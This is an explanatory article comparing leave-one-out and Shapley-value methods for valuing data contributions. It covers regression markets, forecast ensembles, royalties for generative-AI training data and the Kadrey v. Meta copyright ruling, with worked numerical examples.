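In a regression market, a buyer who wants to predict some quantity pays sellers for measurements that improve the prediction. For example, a wind-farm operator might buy measurements from two neighbouring sites to forecast its own output. LOO and Shapley payments are easy to compare in this case. Suppose each seller's measurements have a correlation of r with the operator's output and ρ with each other, and utility is R², the share of the variation in output that a linear regression explains. Either seller alone gives an R² of r², and the two together give 2r²/(1 + ρ). Each seller's scores are therefore

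$$\mathrm{LOO} = r^2\,\frac{1-\rho}{1+\rho}, \qquad \phi = \frac{r^2}{1+\rho}$$

The LOO score is the Shapley value multiplied by 1 − ρ. With r = 0.6, the figures are:

| Correlation between the sellers' data | R² with both | LOO, each seller | Shapley, each seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| −0.2 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

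Neighbouring sites have similar weather, so the first row is probably the most realistic. If the operator can cancel only one subscription, LOO correctly shows that cancelling reduces the forecast's value by just 0.02. If the operator paid both sellers by LOO, they would receive about a tenth of what their combined data are worth, and might have little reason to keep their instruments running. In the last row, LOO payments add up to 1.08 for a forecast worth 0.90. The copying problem that Falconer, Kazempour and Pinson studied in these markets is the extreme case in which ρ equals 1. LOO then gives each seller nothing, while the Shapley value gives each half of r².

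The market's designers also have to decide whether to calculate R² on the data used to estimate the regression or on new data. Adding an input to a least-squares regression never worsens its fit to the data used to estimate it, so no seller can have a negative score on those data. On new data, an input can make forecasts worse. Paying sellers for performance on new data rewards them for improving forecasts, which is what the buyer wants, but sellers then bear the risk that their data will forecast poorly in a given month.

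LOO can also score the members of a forecast ensemble, which averages several forecasts. Suppose forecasters A and B always give the same forecast, with a mean squared error of 4. C's forecast has a mean squared error of 9, its errors are uncorrelated with theirs, and none of the forecasts is too high or too low on average. The simple average of all three has a mean squared error of 2.78. Removing either A or B raises it to 3.25, and removing C raises it to 4, so the LOO scores for A, B and C are 0.47, 0.47 and 1.22. C is the least accurate forecaster alone but the most valuable member of the ensemble, because its errors partly cancel the others'.

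A and B are identical, but both have positive scores because removing either one gives C too much weight. If the organiser chose the best weights each time, removing A would change nothing and A's score would be zero. When calculating LOO, an organiser should therefore weight the remaining forecasts as it would if a forecaster really left.

The Shapley value also requires choosing what to use when there are no forecasts. If the fallback is a historical average with a mean squared error of 16, the Shapley values are 5.12, 5.12 and 2.99, so C ranks last. A worse fallback, with an error of 25, would add 3 to every value and make the payments more equal. LOO doesn't depend on the fallback when there are at least two forecasters, which is an advantage when deciding whom to drop from an existing ensemble.

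### Royalties for generative models

LOO has also influenced proposals for paying copyright owners. Junwei Deng and Jiaqi Ma proposed sharing revenue from AI-generated music using TRAK, an attribution method that Wang and colleagues group with approximations of LOO. In a later proposal, from 2024, Wang and colleagues make each owner's royalty proportional to the owner's Shapley value for the particular picture or text sold, counting negative values as zero. A company with millions of sales a day would score a sample of them and apply the average shares to its total revenue.

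Wang and colleagues make two arguments against LOO. The first is the problem of duplicated data described earlier, which is a strong objection to LOO as a basis for royalties. The second is that LOO scores may shrink towards zero when there are many owners. Shrinkage alone would not change anyone's royalty if all the scores shrank in proportion. Training noise is a more serious difficulty, but it affects Shapley values too. Wang and colleagues expect very small data sources to receive minimal and possibly noisy royalties.

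In one experiment, the "owners" were whole classes of text. A language model with 410 million parameters was trained on general web text, then fine-tuned on different combinations of five sources. Each source was scored by how much it helped the model produce a medical abstract. The collection of medical abstracts had the highest Shapley value, and full medical papers also scored well. Wikipedia had a small positive value, and European Parliament proceedings, much of which are not in English, had a negative one. These results are sensible, but they show only that the method can identify the obviously relevant source, not whether the royalties would be fair when several sources are about equally relevant.

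Another experiment shows a weakness of paying by shares. Wang and colleagues asked an image generator for Coca-Cola and DHL logos, which none of the four participating brands had supplied. The four brands received nearly equal shares, which the researchers consider appropriate because the images had no direct connection to any of the brands. But shares always add up to 100%, so the four would collect the same total royalty for a Coca-Cola logo as for one of their own. A scheme could avoid this by paying less when the owners' works raise the probability of the image only slightly.

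Wang and colleagues also suggest setting the developer's share of the revenue by treating the developer as another player, without whom every coalition is worth nothing. In the running example, the developer's Shapley value is half of each single contributor's dividend, a third of each pair's and a quarter of the trio's, which comes to 16.5 − 6 + 0.75 = 11.25 points. That leaves 37.5% of the revenue for data. At $1,000 a point, A and B would each receive about $2,060 and C about $2,625. Under LOO, the developer would score the full 18 points and C another 6, so the payments would exceed the revenue. The Shapley shares add up to the revenue, but they ignore costs, so a developer would receive the same share whether training cost $1,000 or $1 million.

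### One book and all the books

Meta made a leave-one-out argument in court in *Kadrey v. Meta*, where thirteen authors sued it for using pirated copies of their books to train its Llama language models. Meta's *Reply in Support of Its Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025) argues that any one book makes a negligible contribution to a model's performance. It concludes that the authors' books have no significant economic value as training data and that no market for licensing them could form. The figure of less than 0.06% that Futurism attributes to Meta's expert witness supports the claim that each book's contribution is negligible.

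That first step is plausible, but it does not tell us what books are worth together. Suppose a model's gain from k interchangeable books is

$$g(k) = 10\left(1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + k/1000}}\right)$$

points, and each point is worth $10 million to the developer. With 200,000 books, the gain is 9.29 points. The table shows what the developer would lose by removing some of them.

| Books removed | Loss in points | Loss in money |
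|---|---|---|
| one | 0.0000018 | $18 |
| 5% | 0.018 | $180,000 |
| half | 0.29 | $2.9 million |
| 90% | 1.48 | $14.8 million |
| all | 9.29 | $92.9 million |

The LOO scores of all 200,000 books add up to about $3.5 million, less than 4% of the books' combined value. Removing one book lowers that value only slightly because so many similar books remain, but the loss from each removal rises steeply once few are left. The Shapley value would give each book an equal share of the combined value, about $465. The formula is only an illustration, but any utility with strongly diminishing returns behaves similarly.

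An effect as small as 0.0000018 points would also be impossible to measure by retraining, even though it is not zero. With the 0.3-point standard deviation used earlier, estimating it with a standard error half its size would take more than 200 billion trainings of each kind.

Meta's argument about the cost of negotiating was stronger. It argued that authors usually keep the relevant rights, so a developer would need hundreds of thousands of separate negotiations or more. If a negotiation costs $500, that is more than the $18 one book adds and more than the book's Shapley value of $465, so no developer would negotiate for it alone. A licence for many books might still be worthwhile because it spreads that cost.

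Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California made a similar point in his *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025). Even if one book is worth too little to justify its own negotiation, he wrote, developers would presumably want to license many books together. He also cited evidence that Meta valued books highly as a group. One employee called them the "best resources we can think of", and the company's head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on licences.

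Chhabria nevertheless ruled for Meta, and the value of a single book did not decide the case. He held that the authors had no legal right to the market for licensing books as training data, so it did not matter whether such a market could exist. He saw more promise in the argument that AI-generated books could flood the market and reduce sales of human-written ones, but the authors had offered no meaningful evidence of this. The ruling applies only to these thirteen authors.

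For that argument, the relevant comparison removes a whole class of sources. Chhabria explained that courts should compare the present situation with one in which developers had never trained language models on copyrighted books. He reasoned that a model trained only on public-domain books would presumably lag well behind, because language models improve with more text. This was an inference, since nobody had given him results from two such models.

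The loss could be smaller than the quality of the books suggests. About two thirds of the training data for the first two versions of Llama came from Common Crawl, a collection of web pages, and web pages repeat much of what books contain. The earlier experiment on 50 facts also found that a model can rely on documents with no obvious link to what it has learned. But Chhabria cited evidence that books are especially good for teaching models to handle long passages, and short web pages may not replace them for that purpose.

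The U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, notes that the ruling also treated copying entire books as reasonable because "LLMs work better if they are trained on more high-quality material". This is consistent with the claim that a single book adds almost nothing if returns diminish, since many tiny improvements can add up to a large one. But a developer who relies on the total benefit to justify copying everything can't fairly use the marginal benefit to show that the whole collection is worthless.

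The figure that matters in a negotiation depends on who can withdraw together. In the example, a single author who refuses a licence costs the developer $18, which LOO measures correctly. Even if every author had the right to refuse, the developer could license the cheapest tenth of the books and keep about 84% of the benefit of using them all. Authors could claim much more of the $92.9 million if they negotiated as one group.

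Large publishers fall between these cases. In May 2026, Elsevier, Cengage, Hachette, Macmillan, McGraw Hill and the novelist Scott Turow sued Meta over the training of Llama. Batliner (2026), of the law firm Holland & Knight, writes that the case could influence how courts assess fair use when plaintiffs have evidence of harm to licensing markets. If the publishers scored their contributions, it would be more natural to score each publisher's whole catalogue than each book. In the example, a catalogue with 5% of the books is worth only $180,000 at the margin, but this assumes that all books are interchangeable. Scientific journals or specialised textbooks could have a much higher LOO score on medical or technical questions if few other sources covered them.

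Meta's own documents suggest that developers think this way. According to Meta, its later strategy was to use licensing deals as a "surgical lever" to obtain small amounts of necessary data that it could not get by other means. Such data have high LOO scores. If the market worked only this way, developers would pay for rare material and most authors would get nothing, even though their books together improved the model.

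### Choices that change the payments

Paying by Shapley value would give those authors something, but the amounts would depend on choices that the fairness axioms do not settle. *The surprising amount of arbitrariness in Shapley-value data valuation* (2025) argues that analysts must make many decisions to apply the Shapley value to data, many of them unrelated to the machine-learning task. If the values are sensitive to these decisions, a payment can be arbitrary even when it satisfies every axiom.

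In the running example, at $1,000 a point, the Shapley payments to A, B and C are $5,500, $5,500 and $7,000. Suppose instead that customers would pay $3,000 for a 9-point model, $15,000 for a 12-point model and $18,000 for an 18-point model, because most of them need at least 12 points. If the analyst measures utility by this revenue, the payments become $7,500, $7,500 and $3,000. Both calculations satisfy all four axioms and divide the full model's $18,000, but C receives the highest payment in the first and the lowest in the second.

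C ranks first by LOO in both cases, scoring $6,000 in the first and $3,000 in the second. LOO ranks contributors by how badly the model does without them, so its order stays the same under any change of scale that still gives better models higher numbers. The Shapley value also compares gains at different levels of performance, so stretching one part of the scale can change its order. LOO's ranking is therefore more dependable when an analyst knows which models are better but not by how much, though LOO still can't separate A from B or justify a particular payment.

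LOO is just as exposed to choices that change which model is better, such as the test set or how the analyst prepares the data. In addition to the experiments on missing entries described earlier, Naggita and LaChance examined what happens when a developer uses scores to discard data. In a dataset of climate simulations, 91.3% of the runs had succeeded and the rest had crashed. Two approximations of the Shapley value tended to give the crashes lower values, so discarding low-valued records made crashes an even smaller share of the data. With LOO, the imbalance grew when they discarded high-valued records instead.

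Naggita and LaChance conclude that such scores may be unsuitable for setting prices in data markets. Their experiments scored single records, and the effects could be smaller for whole organisations. But a hospital that mostly treats a rare condition could face the same problem if the test set contained few patients like its own. If the contributors and the developer agree on choices such as the test set before anyone calculates a score, those choices may still be arbitrary, but neither side can pick the version that pays it best.
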